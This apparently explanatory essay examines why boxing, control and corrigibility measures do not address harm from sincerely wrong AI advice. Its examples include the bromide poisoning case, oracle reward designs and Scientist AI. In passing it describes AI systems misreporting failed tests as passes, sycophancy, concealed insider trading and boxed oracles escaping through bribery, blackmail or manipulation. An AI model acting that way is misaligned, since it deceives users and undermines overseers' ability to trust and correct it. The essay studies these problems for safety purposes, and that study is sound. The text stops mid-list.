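# Why boxing, control and corrigibility measures miss harms from honest advisory error

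## What honest advisory error is and how it does harm

Honest advisory error is a wrong answer from an AI system that has no hidden aim and reports what it takes to be true. It does harm only when people act on it, as when a patient changes a dose, an engineer approves a design, or a ministry builds a budget because of a wrong answer. Human advisers make the same kind of error, but a single AI model can give the same bad advice to far more people. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

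The clearest case is an oracle, which in AI safety means an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. An oracle has no tools, accounts or machinery, so there seems to be little to contain. Most proposals for containing AI restrict what a system can do, watch it for bad intent or make sure that people can switch it off. A sincerely mistaken oracle passes all of these checks because it only answers questions, has no bad intent and does not resist being switched off. People who follow its answer may still come to serious harm.

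### Honesty without accuracy

*Truthful AI* (2021), a paper proposing standards for what AI systems assert, separates three properties that everyday talk of trustworthy AI tends to run together. They apply to every statement S that a system might make:

- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.
- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.

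An honest system with no false beliefs makes only true statements, because it states S only if it believes S, and believes S only if S is true. An honest system with some false beliefs can still say false things. Honest advisory error occurs when a system states S and believes S, but S is false. Making the system more honest cannot fix this, since it already states only what it believes. More accurate beliefs can prevent the error. Silence can too, but a system that never answers is useless as an adviser.

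*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's beliefs in a way that researchers can test. The team assembled 1,500 test cases, each built around a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They asked the model about the fact three times in a neutral way and took a consistent answer as its belief. They also placed the model in a situation that rewarded a falsehood and recorded what it said. They defined a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made to get someone to accept it as true, and inaccuracy as a false belief. Across 27 models, those with more training compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60).

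Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may lie more or less often. But among the models tested, accuracy and honesty moved in opposite directions, so a high honesty score is weak evidence about how often a model's sincere answers are right.

The method also assumes that the model has a stable belief to find. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations, can in some cases show what a system assesses to be true. A false statement is then dishonest if the system assesses it as false, and incompetent if the system assesses it as true. When researchers cannot tell what the system assesses to be true, if anything, honesty has no operational definition, so calling many real answers "honest" is an unchecked assumption.

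Lies are also harder to distinguish from honest errors in systems with many parts. *Truthful AI* compares such a system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false. We might call the company a liar, though not her. Partly for this reason, the paper favours a standard that ignores motive. It targets "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. This standard serves people who follow bad advice, since a lie and an honest error with the same wording do them the same damage. Motive does matter when choosing a safeguard, because one that works by detecting deceit will not catch an error in a sincere answer.

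### Where the borders run

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's division of AI risks into four areas. They grouped harms that call for similar safeguards, which depends largely on who, if anyone, means harm:

- Misuse: a user intentionally instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
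- Mistakes: the AI produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or controls would have prevented it.

Most honest advisory errors are mistakes in this sense. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that mistook a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested glue to make cheese stick to pizza. They also describe a more worrying possibility, in which an AI makes the wrong recommendation for a patient because it sees only the digital records. Medical staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, and nothing in the AI's inputs would show that it was missing.

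Misuse is easy to distinguish from honest advisory error, because the answer may be correct and the harm comes from a questioner who intended it. Lying and sabotage are harder to distinguish, because the text can look the same. One of DeepMind's examples of misalignment is an AI that gives confident answers that withstand human scrutiny, even though it knows they are wrong. An honest adviser with a false belief could give the same answers word for word.

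The division therefore depends on the word "knowingly", which DeepMind interprets very broadly. A system counts as misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. Shah and colleagues call a reason intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, so it must be present in the model or its training process. The model need not be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect it. Extrinsic reasons lie in the environment. If an AI tells a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody has mentioned the funeral, the reason for the harm is extrinsic and the joke counts as a mistake.

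This broad definition counts some sincere errors as misalignment. A footnote in the paper includes cases where training taught the model to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. The example is a stock-trading system whose training rewarded profit and punished insider trading only when someone detected it. The system may sincerely believe that its trades were legitimate, perhaps because the fraudulent step is no longer in its memory. If its owner asks whether the trades were lawful and it answers yes, it is not lying by the MASK definition, because its statement matches its belief, but DeepMind still counts it as misaligned.

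There is a practical reason to draw the line there. Overseers who knew everything in the model, including habits it cannot describe, could find the trading system's flaw by looking inside it. They could not find the unmentioned funeral that way, or the conversation on the ward that never reached the patient's file. Shah and colleagues accept that full knowledge of what a system knows would not catch harmful side effects the system did not know about. Their line therefore separates errors that people could in principle find by examining the model from those they can find only by examining the world.

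Honest advisory error falls on both sides of that border, because an error counts as honest if the system is sincere when it answers, whatever made it wrong. The trading system's answer qualifies, and so does the recommendation based on an incomplete patient record. Bengio and colleagues instead divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they class both unreliable answers and loss of control over AI as malfunctions. That grouping suits a survey of what can go wrong, but the two problems need quite different remedies.

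Sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they seem to want to hear, is a borderline case of honest error. Shah and colleagues class it as misalignment and cite an experiment in which users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model's evaluation agreed with the user's view 80% of the time. A fairly good test for sycophancy is to ask the question again without the opinion. If the verdict changes, the first answer followed the user and was not an honest estimate. The test fails where training on human approval has also shifted the underlying estimate, because the error is then sincere and the verdict stays the same whether or not the user gives an opinion.

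Overselling of unfinished work is harder to classify. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is an essay about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. It describes systems that barely try on tasks whose results are very hard to check. It also describes "apparent success seeking", a tendency to make work look successful, and suggests that training can reward it. If a model's own record shows a failed test and its summary reports a pass, the summary is not an honest error. But suppose that another copy of the model, with no access to the record, reads the summary and passes it on to a manager. Like the company spokesperson, that copy makes an honest advisory error, even though the summary it relied on was not honest.

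### Boxing, control and corrigibility

Boxing means confining an AI so that it can reach the world only through a narrow, supervised channel. A boxed system might run on a computer with no network connection and output only text that a person reads. Researchers proposed boxing for an AI that would act on the world by itself if it could, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or taking over equipment. If the box holds, the AI can't do these things, but it is still more or less an oracle whose answers reach people.

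AI control is a set of safeguards meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if misaligned AIs intentionally try to subvert them, a standard set out in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. These safeguards are aimed at scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does, much as a bank might with an employee who could be stealing.

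A system is corrigible if it accepts and assists correction or shutdown by the people in charge. Corrigibility is meant to address the worry that a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal afterwards. The people in charge of a corrigible system still have to notice when they should correct it or shut it down.

Boxing, control and corrigibility measures all address real dangers, and an AI that was both hostile and mistaken would be worse than one that was only mistaken. But these measures deal with what a system does, or might try to do, against the wishes of the people around it. An honest adviser that gives a wrong answer is still doing what those people asked.

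### From question to harm

The path from a wrong answer to an injury or a loss has eight steps.

1. *Question.* A person asks something, and usually leaves out context that seems obvious or irrelevant.
2. *Estimate.* The model arrives at an answer from its training and from whatever the question contains.
3. *Stated answer.* The estimate becomes words, with or without caveats. Calibration matters at this point, meaning the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.
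4. *Belief.* The person reads the answer and takes it to be true, more or less firmly. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it, can make the belief firmer than it ought to be.
5. *Decision.* The person settles on a course, alone or with others, and the answer may be one reason among several.
6. *Action.* Someone carries out the decision.
7. *Result.* The world responds, sometimes at once and sometimes years later.
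8. *Feedback.* Someone notices the result, connects it with the advice and tells a person who can correct the model or warn others.

The AI only makes the estimate and states the answer. Everything after that happens among people and things, which restrictions on the AI's own conduct don't control. Feedback is the step most likely to fail, because someone has to trace a bad outcome back to a conversation that may have left no record.

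A medical case shows the whole path from advice to harm, and how hard that path can be to reconstruct. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre; the upper limit of the reference range is 7.3. Bromism, or bromide poisoning, is now rare, but it was fairly common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide salts. The man left hospital after three weeks and was stable at a check-up two weeks later.

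As he recovered, he explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. He read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, so he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

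Much of this was the man's own doing. He came up with the idea of eliminating chloride and decided to test it on himself without a doctor. He kept taking the bromide even as warning signs appeared: acne, fatigue, insomnia, slight unsteadiness and unusual thirst. The first evidence in hospital was also misleading, because the laboratory's standard test registers bromide as chloride and so showed that his chloride was high. The doctors worked out the answer with help from poison control specialists. Other doctors could learn of it from a journal article, but feedback of that kind is slow.

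Nobody can now recover the man's exchange with ChatGPT, and Eichenberger and colleagues had no access to the conversation log. They infer from the dates that he used either version 3.5 or version 4.0, and they think the reply was probably about some other use of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide and mentioned that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Later accounts are more certain than the case report. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap to him. The case report does not establish that, nor does it establish what the man asked, whether he mentioned food, or whether the reply contained a warning that he ignored.

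It is also unclear whether the answer was false. A statement that bromide can replace chloride in a cleaning product may well be true. If so, the fault lay in what the reply left out, and the harm occurred because a reader applied it to a purpose that the model had no information about. A measure of harm should still count this as an error, so the relevant rate has to include answers that mislead by omission as well as false answers.

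Newer systems do better on this question. In October 2026 Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put it to four chatbots, and none repeated the mistake. He thinks the remaining problem is what the answers leave out. His test was informal and the question had been in the news for over a year, so the result is poor evidence about equally dangerous questions that no newspaper has covered.

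### How much harm to expect

A short formula brings the steps together:

**expected harm = n × e × a × (1 − c) × L**

- n is the number of decisions on which people consult the AI.
- e is the harmful error rate, the share of answers that would do harm if someone followed them.
- a is the chance that people act on a wrong answer.
- c is the chance that someone catches the error in time, before the loss occurs.
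- L is the loss per case.

The estimate and the stated answer determine e. Belief, decision and action determine a, while c depends on who can notice and how long the result takes to arrive. Feedback has no symbol because it acts on the next round, by lowering e or raising c. A reviewer's rejection of a bad answer can count under either a or c, as long as it is counted only once.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the risk-management standard ISO 31000 as advising people to rank risks by their impact weighted by their likelihood. The formula applies this standard method to advice.

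If an AI advises on 10,000 decisions with a harmful error rate of 1%, it gives 100 harmful answers. If people act on 60% of those, and someone catches half of the 60 in time, 30 people come to harm. The expected harm is 30 × L. These figures are invented only to show how the quantities combine.

The example assumes that errors are independent, as they might be if 10,000 people consulted 10,000 different advisers. The number of people harmed then averages 30, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the chance of 60 or more being harmed is roughly one in a million. Now suppose that one model advises everybody on the same matter and has a 1% chance of being wrong for all of them. There is a 99% chance that nobody is harmed, and a 1% chance that the model gives 10,000 harmful answers, people act on 6,000 of them, and 3,000 people are harmed at once. The average is still 30 (1% of 3,000), but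 the standard deviation is about 300.

Expected harm is the same in these two situations, but the difference matters to a hospital system or an insurer. Existing institutions can handle thirty separate injuries and learn from them one at a time. But 3,000 simultaneous injuries may exceed what they can treat or pay for, and the early cases come too late to warn the rest. L itself may therefore rise when many errors arrive together. Anyone assessing a safeguard should also look at the size of the bad case, as well as the average.

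Averages can also mislead when a model is most error-prone on the decisions with the highest stakes, which is plausible for new or rare problems. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 decisions are unusual and that getting one wrong causes a loss of 100, compared with 1 for each of the others. Suppose too that the model is wrong on 20 of the unusual decisions and 80 of the rest. The overall error rate is still 1%, and the average loss at stake per decision is about 2, so the formula with averages gives an expected harm of about 60. The formula has to be applied to each group separately, which gives a total of 624.

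It also counts gross harm, without subtracting the harm from mistakes people would have made without AI advice. If they would have been wrong 3% of the time, an adviser that is wrong 1% of the time has spared them some harm. Refusing all advice would bring a to zero but throw away the 9,900 good answers in the example along with the 100 bad ones. The best measures lower a for wrong answers without changing it for right ones.

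People disagree about how large the total harm might be in reality. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about risks including false or misleading information, a category that covers inadvertent AI errors that people then act on. For this category, the experts gave an average 12.8% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimate is based on the experts' beliefs, with no track record to support it, and the category is much wider than honest advice. The same experts ranked overreliance and unsafe use eighth among their top concerns but only 20th of 24 risks by severity.

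Shah and colleagues are less worried about mistakes, and leave them outside the scope of their paper because ordinary safety engineering should deal with most of them. But they name military use and research as two settings where a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. In research, an AI might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Such decisions are rare, so n is small, perhaps one, but L is enormous, and c may be close to zero if nobody can recall what has been released. A low average across millions of everyday questions therefore doesn't show that such a decision is safe.

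To judge a safeguard against honest advisory error, we therefore need to know which of the quantities n, e, a, c and L it changes, in which direction, and whether it makes errors less likely to affect everyone at once. Some measures will change none of these quantities. Others may increase the harm through false reassurance, which means raising people's confidence in advice without making the advice more accurate. Suppose a company shows convincingly that its model is not scheming, and in response users act on 80% of wrong answers instead of 60%. With everything else in the example unchanged, the number of people harmed rises from 30 to 40, even though the company's finding was correct.

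## Boxing and limits on tools, resources and output

Boxing an AI removes its means of acting without human help. Without a network connection it can't send messages or open accounts, without a link to machinery it can't move anything, and with fixed hardware and a fixed budget it can't acquire more of either. People must still be able to read its answers if it is to be useful as an oracle, an AI that only answers questions.

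Boxing still lets users read an AI's answers, so an honest mistake in its advice can harm those who act on it. The man who replaced his table salt with bromide after consulting a chatbot ordered the bromide himself, and a chatbot on a sealed computer could have shown him the same text.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle far more intelligent than its keepers. Capability control limits what the oracle can do. For example, physical isolation would keep it away from networks and machines, and rationing its information would hinder it from planning an escape or understanding its guards. Motivational control tries to give the oracle goals that don't set it against people. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Their concern was a powerful system with flawed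 goals. Rationing an honest oracle's information mostly does harm, because an adviser that knows less is likely to be wrong more often.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a box that works perfectly. Even then, a clever oracle might use its answers to get out, for instance through bribery, blackmail or feigned benevolence. They note that in informal role-playing games, people playing the oracle have persuaded their supervisors to release them surprisingly often. They therefore assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that values escape above everything else and has at least one possible output that would get it released. A design that is safe under those assumptions should also be safe with weaker systems.

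That reasoning is sound for manipulation but not for error, because an arbitrarily intelligent oracle would be the most able to manipulate people but is also likely to be among the most accurate. A design that passes this test can still do harm when the system inside it is less capable and often wrong.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first design is an oracle that answers as though nobody will ever read what it writes. It receives the reward

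**R = I_E × S(F, o)**

- F is the quantity people ask about, such as a company's profit next quarter.
- o is the oracle's output, here its forecast of F.
- E is erasure, an event that happens at random with a small probability. The forecast then stays hidden from everyone, while an automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the forecast against it.
- I_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't.
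- S is a proper scoring rule, a way of marking forecasts that gives the best expected mark to a forecaster who reports the expected value of F.

A common proper scoring rule is minus the squared error, −(F − o)², where F is the forecast and o is the outcome. Suppose a profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. A forecast of 6 is off by 2 either way, so its expected score is −4. A forecast of 8 is right half the time and off by 4 the other half, so its expected score is −8. The oracle does best by reporting 6.

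Most of the time no erasure happens, and the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the forecast. Its expected reward is the probability of erasure multiplied by its expected score when erasure happens. When erasure happens, nobody has seen the forecast, so it cannot change F, and the oracle's best output is the expected value of F in a world where the forecast stays hidden. A message that tricked readers into releasing the oracle would bring no reward, because the reward is already zero by the time anyone reads it.

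Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give a general test that explains why erasure works. They draw a system's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and remove any links that carry information the system doesn't need for its decision. The system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to its reward. For an ordinary oracle rewarded for predicting well, such a chain runs from readers' reactions, through later events, to the score, and erasure breaks it.

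The design needs an automatic scorer that the oracle can't manipulate, and questions precise enough for it to score. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, the answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure and enters the result. The design also requires that people not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

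Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i, so profits ran from 25 down to 0. If people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, which learned only from erased forecasts. As training went on, its error fell to zero on forecasts that nobody read, but not on forecasts that people read.

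One company shows why. Suppose that it would make a profit of 6 if nobody read the forecast. A fully trained oracle forecasts 6, people read this, and the profit becomes

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The forecast is 1.8 too low. Correcting it to 7.8 doesn't help, because publishing 7.8 would move the profit to 8.88. The only forecast that comes true after people read it is the number q for which

q = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × q

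This gives 0.4 × q = 4.2, so q is 10.5. The same arithmetic applies to the other companies, and a fully trained oracle's published forecasts are each off by 30% of the forecast value. If people ask about each company equally often, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 4.4.

The oracle's answer of 6 is honest and correct for a world without its forecast, but a reader errs by taking it as an answer about the actual world. Sometimes people do need to know about the world without the forecast. A flood warning, for example, should describe what will happen if nobody moves, even though forecasters hope evacuation will make it false. For a profit forecast, a label stating which question the oracle answered would help, but readers would still have to estimate their own effect on the result.

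Experience will not correct the mistake either, because the oracle gets feedback only from erased forecasts and so never receives the profit of 7.8 as feedback. Rewarding it for the accuracy of published forecasts would supply that feedback, but it would also make the reward depend on readers' reactions again and restore the oracle's motive to manipulate them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to avoid this trade-off by separating the model that predicts from the software that selects what to publish. The model estimates what would happen if the software published a given number, and the software searches for a number that would still be the model's prediction once people had seen it. In the example, that number is 10.5. In other cases there may be several such numbers, or none, and the software then needs explicit rules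 for choosing what to publish. Self-fulfilling answers can all be accurate and still differ greatly in how much good or harm they do.

The errors discussed so far are caused by publication. The counterfactual oracle also makes ordinary errors. The experiment's setup kept these small, because the same 26 companies came up repeatedly and each one's hidden profit never changed, but a doctor or a minister often asks about something that has happened only a few times, or never.

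### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much the oracle can transmit. People draw up a list of permitted answers that they think could not lead to the oracle's release. One method is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. In the extreme version, the oracle can answer only yes or no, which is one bit of information.

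An oracle that can output only a single bit probably can't persuade anyone to let it out of its box, but that bit can still be a wrong answer. If an engineer asks whether a bridge can carry a 60-tonne load and the oracle wrongly answers yes, the bridge may collapse just as it would after a wrong answer of twenty pages. The length of a message limits how much manipulation it can contain, but the damage from an error depends on the decision based on it, and that damage may be enormous.

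Short answers can make errors harder to catch. An oracle limited to yes or no gives the same answer whether it is 55% or 99% sure, and it cannot add that its estimate assumes dry weather. A reviewer who might have noticed a bad assumption in a written explanation has no explanation to check. Allowing a third answer, "unsure", would recover part of the lost information. It would raise the capacity of the message from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits, which is unlikely to help an oracle escape.

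Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one is rewarded for answers that people read. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an oracle asked which stock on a list of m companies will do best over the next week. If its choice ranks r-th, it receives (m − r)/(m − 1), which is 1 for the best stock and 0 for the worst. The reward must depend only on the current question, because an oracle that cared about later ones could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. Two oracles could also do this, so if people want one of 1,024 possible answers and ask each oracle for five of its ten bits, they need to verify the first half before they ask for the second.

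Another risk of the stock question is that investors who learn the answer may bid up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The worst questions are those where predicting an unlikely outcome makes it likely. This advice guards against some honest errors as well as manipulation, because it rules out questions whose answers would change what they describe.

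Another proposal, a sensible one, deals with questions that have no obvious right answer, such as which research project to fund. People would fund the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Over time, the comparison would show whether the advice was good. That benefit comes from following up the results, so people would get it even if the oracle's answers had no length limit.

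### Limits on search, tools and compute

A box with no network connection also stops the model from looking things up. Since 2025, several teams have measured the effect by asking models the same questions with and without web search.

OpenAI published hallucination rates for GPT-5 (2025) on tests of long factual answers, in one chart with browsing disabled and in another with it enabled. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) reports tests on the rules for shipping hazardous cargo, including questions that require looking up an entry in the official list of dangerous goods. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) describes a small experiment in which two modest open models answered French trivia questions. The table gives the share of false statements for OpenAI's tests and the share of wrong answers for the other two papers.

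| Test | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (FActScore) | GPT-5, thinking version | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Dangerous-goods lookup | GPT-5.4 Mini | 67.8% | 18.1% |
| French trivia | Qwen3.5-9B | 53% | 21% |
| French trivia | Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 37% |

On the first test, removing search more than triples the error rate. If harmful errors rise in proportion, so does the expected harm from the same number of questions. A shipping clerk who asked the smaller GPT-5.4 model about a cargo would get a wrong answer about two times in three without search and less than one time in five with it.

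Stronger models often gain less from search. On the dangerous-goods questions, search improved Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only 5.6 percentage points, and each answer cost 538 times as much. A limit on spending could therefore have much the same effect as a limit on network access. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), search consistently helped models detect and correct false statements, but strong models improved only slightly, and weak models with search could still do worse than the best models without it.

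Search can also introduce errors. *Look It Up* (2025) compared answers question by question and found that search corrected more answers than it spoiled in every model tested, though many answers stayed wrong even after a search. Search did worse in a preliminary experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), where four models estimated quantities with and without it, using 25 questions per dataset. On matched questions, search gave the better estimate only 39.8% of the time. With search, Claude Sonnet's median error rose by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in that setting, seemed to benefit, and its improvement could have been due to chance.

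These results are compatible if the effect of search depends on the kind of question. A model can copy a shipping rule once it finds the correct entry. When it has to estimate a health statistic, there may be no page that gives the answer, and a loosely related figure can make a good estimate worse. The experiment was small and ran the models at low reasoning effort, so it's a weak basis for denying an adviser access to search.

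A model may also have access to a search tool and not use it. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models that could choose whether to search, but were instructed to do so only for current information or for obscure facts they did not know. Under a rule like that, a model that is confident in a false belief has no reason to search.

There is less evidence on compute. According to its full title, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found that model size helps but extra "reasoning" doesn't always. Running a smaller model to keep the system weak is therefore likely to raise the error rate, while capping thinking time may reduce accuracy only slightly on some tasks.

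Developers can avoid part of the conflict between containment and accuracy by giving the model offline reference works. A search query is an outgoing message, which a hostile system could use to reach the outside world. An offline copy of the shipping code, a drug reference or an encyclopedia lets the model check facts without sending anything out. These copies go out of date, and someone has to choose which ones to include, but for questions with a settled written answer they would restore much of the accuracy lost through boxing.

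### Scientist AI

The oracle designs above are meant to contain or redirect a system that has goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead propose training a system that never acquires goals, an idea they first set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories about what causes what, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system has no lasting goals and carries nothing over from one question to the next.

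Unlike most containment proposals, the Scientist AI proposal also addresses error. Several theories often fit the same data equally well, and a model trained in the usual way may settle on one and be confidently wrong. The Scientist AI is meant to average over all the plausible theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. For example, if two theories about a drug are equally plausible, one might imply a 90% probability of harm and the other 2%. A model that settled on the second theory would report 2%, while the average is 46%, a risk few doctors would ignore.

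If it worked, averaging over theories would prevent some honest errors, which no box can do. It addresses both the estimate and how confidently the system states it. But it helps only if at least one of the theories includes the danger. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and they add that such a system can be mistaken. It may have too little data, poor starting assumptions or too little computing power. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that ideal reasoning would give from the available data. Those can be far from the truth if the data are missing something important, such as a conversation on a hospital ward that nobody wrote down.

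Their formal definition of caution has the same limit. Under this definition, the system fails when it is much more confident than the ideal reasoner would be, for instance when it reports more than 95% and the ideal figure is below 90%. They argue that if the system converges on the ideal, the share of questions on which it fails approaches zero as training continues. But if the ideal reasoner is 97% sure of something false and the system agrees, that doesn't count as a failure. The guarantee also applies only to questions as a group, so any real system may still be overconfident on rare questions, which they compare to experiments in untested conditions that overturn an established theory. A decision about a new technology could easily be one of these.

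Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It relies on the idea that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. They illustrate this with a system that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, and that 1% of possible predictors would make any given one of these mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale. But if one wrong answer is enough to cause the harm, as with a drug dose or a bridge design, the same calculation gives 1%. Bengio and colleagues accordingly place harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes outside the scope of their argument.

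The proposal includes a safeguard that could catch some of these errors. Before the system releases an answer, it estimates how much the release would raise the chance of a specified harm, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. This could work well against misleading omissions. A model with information about bromide's toxicity might detect that somebody asking for a chloride substitute could be planning to eat it. The safeguard would do little about hazards the model has no information on, because the same predictor gives the answer and estimates its danger, and would probably get both wrong. The calculation also treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice, which may be wrong in an emergency.

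Even a perfectly calibrated system gets some answers wrong, and the value of its calibration depends on how people use the stated probabilities. Suppose such a system gives 10,000 answers, 9,000 with 99.5% confidence and 1,000 with 94.5%. Then 45 of the first group and 55 of the second are wrong. People can catch up to 55 of the 100 errors by checking only the 1,000 less certain answers, but they catch none if they accept every answer given with more than 90% confidence.

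Nobody has yet shown that a full Scientist AI works. The 2026 paper specifies what several components must do but doesn't give finished methods for building them, and its claims about accuracy are for the limit as data and computing power grow. *AI Safety* (2026) puts the predictor inside a larger system with independent verification and operational controls. This seems like the right approach to honest error, since a check that uses different information might reveal what the predictor's data left out.

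### Restricting questions and stakes

The limits that reduce harm from honest advisory error are those on what people ask the AI and what they let its answers decide. They lower the number of decisions based on its advice, the error rate and the loss per case, and they work regardless of the AI's goals.

In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, the 100 unusual ones accounted for 600 of the total expected harm of 624. A rule that kept the AI out of those 100 decisions would remove 96% of the harm from its advice while letting people use it for the other 9,900. But someone still has to make the unusual decisions. With AI advice, 6 of the 100 ended in harm, so the rule helps only if fewer than 6 would end in harm when people decide without the AI.

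Choosing questions by how well people can check the answers is often more practical than trying to identify unusual questions in advance. Some of Armstrong and O'Rourke's precautions against manipulation also help here, such as asking questions precise enough to score and breaking a large question into parts that people can verify one at a time. For example, an engineer who asks for the load on each beam of a bridge, rather than only whether the bridge is safe, can compare the figures with a standard calculation.

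A list of permitted answers can also limit the harm from a mistake, if people include only options that would do little damage if wrong. A hospital might let a system choose among three doses that are all within the safe range for a patient. A wrong choice could delay recovery, but it's unlikely to kill. For a low-bandwidth oracle, people instead choose answers that can't help the system escape, so the list could include "Yes, open the bridge" even if the bridge might be unsafe.

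Restrictions on questions can miss harmful exchanges. In the bromide case, a filter that blocked dietary advice might have let the exchange through if neither the question nor the reply mentioned food. Limits on stakes therefore work best when they apply to actions rather than to questions. A spending limit or a rule against untested dose changes applies regardless of where the idea came from or how the person worded the question.

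Some decisions can't be made on a smaller scale to limit the harm. For example, nobody can release a few self-replicating organisms and count on recalling them, so the loss has no useful cap. The remaining restriction is to forbid anyone from basing such a decision on an AI's answer.

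## Corrigibility and the off switch

An off switch lets people run an AI and stop it when something looks bad. Research on corrigibility mostly tries to make sure that the AI won't resist being stopped. But people have to set limits on questions and stakes before they know which answers will be wrong.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list at least four requirements for a corrigible AI:

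1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems, which must be corrigible too.

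An honest oracle that gives a wrong answer can meet all four conditions. It doesn't resist shutdown, it believes what it tells people, its off switch works, and it builds nothing. Soares and colleagues ideally also wanted a system that in some sense understands that it may be flawed. They thought nobody was close to formalising that, so they studied the shutdown button as a small model of the wider problem.

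### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give conditions under which an off switch guarantees that an AI does at least as much good as harm on average. Their running example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. It might manipulate a user into staying, or open a new chat window after she asks it to stop. The model has four quantities:

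- H is the human's request, and H = 0 means that she asks for shutdown.
- S is what the AI does, and S = 0 means that it has shut down, along with any systems it created.
- U is how well things turn out for her, with 0 as a neutral level. U₀ is how well they would turn out if the AI shut down.
- I is the information she has when she decides.

The three conditions are:

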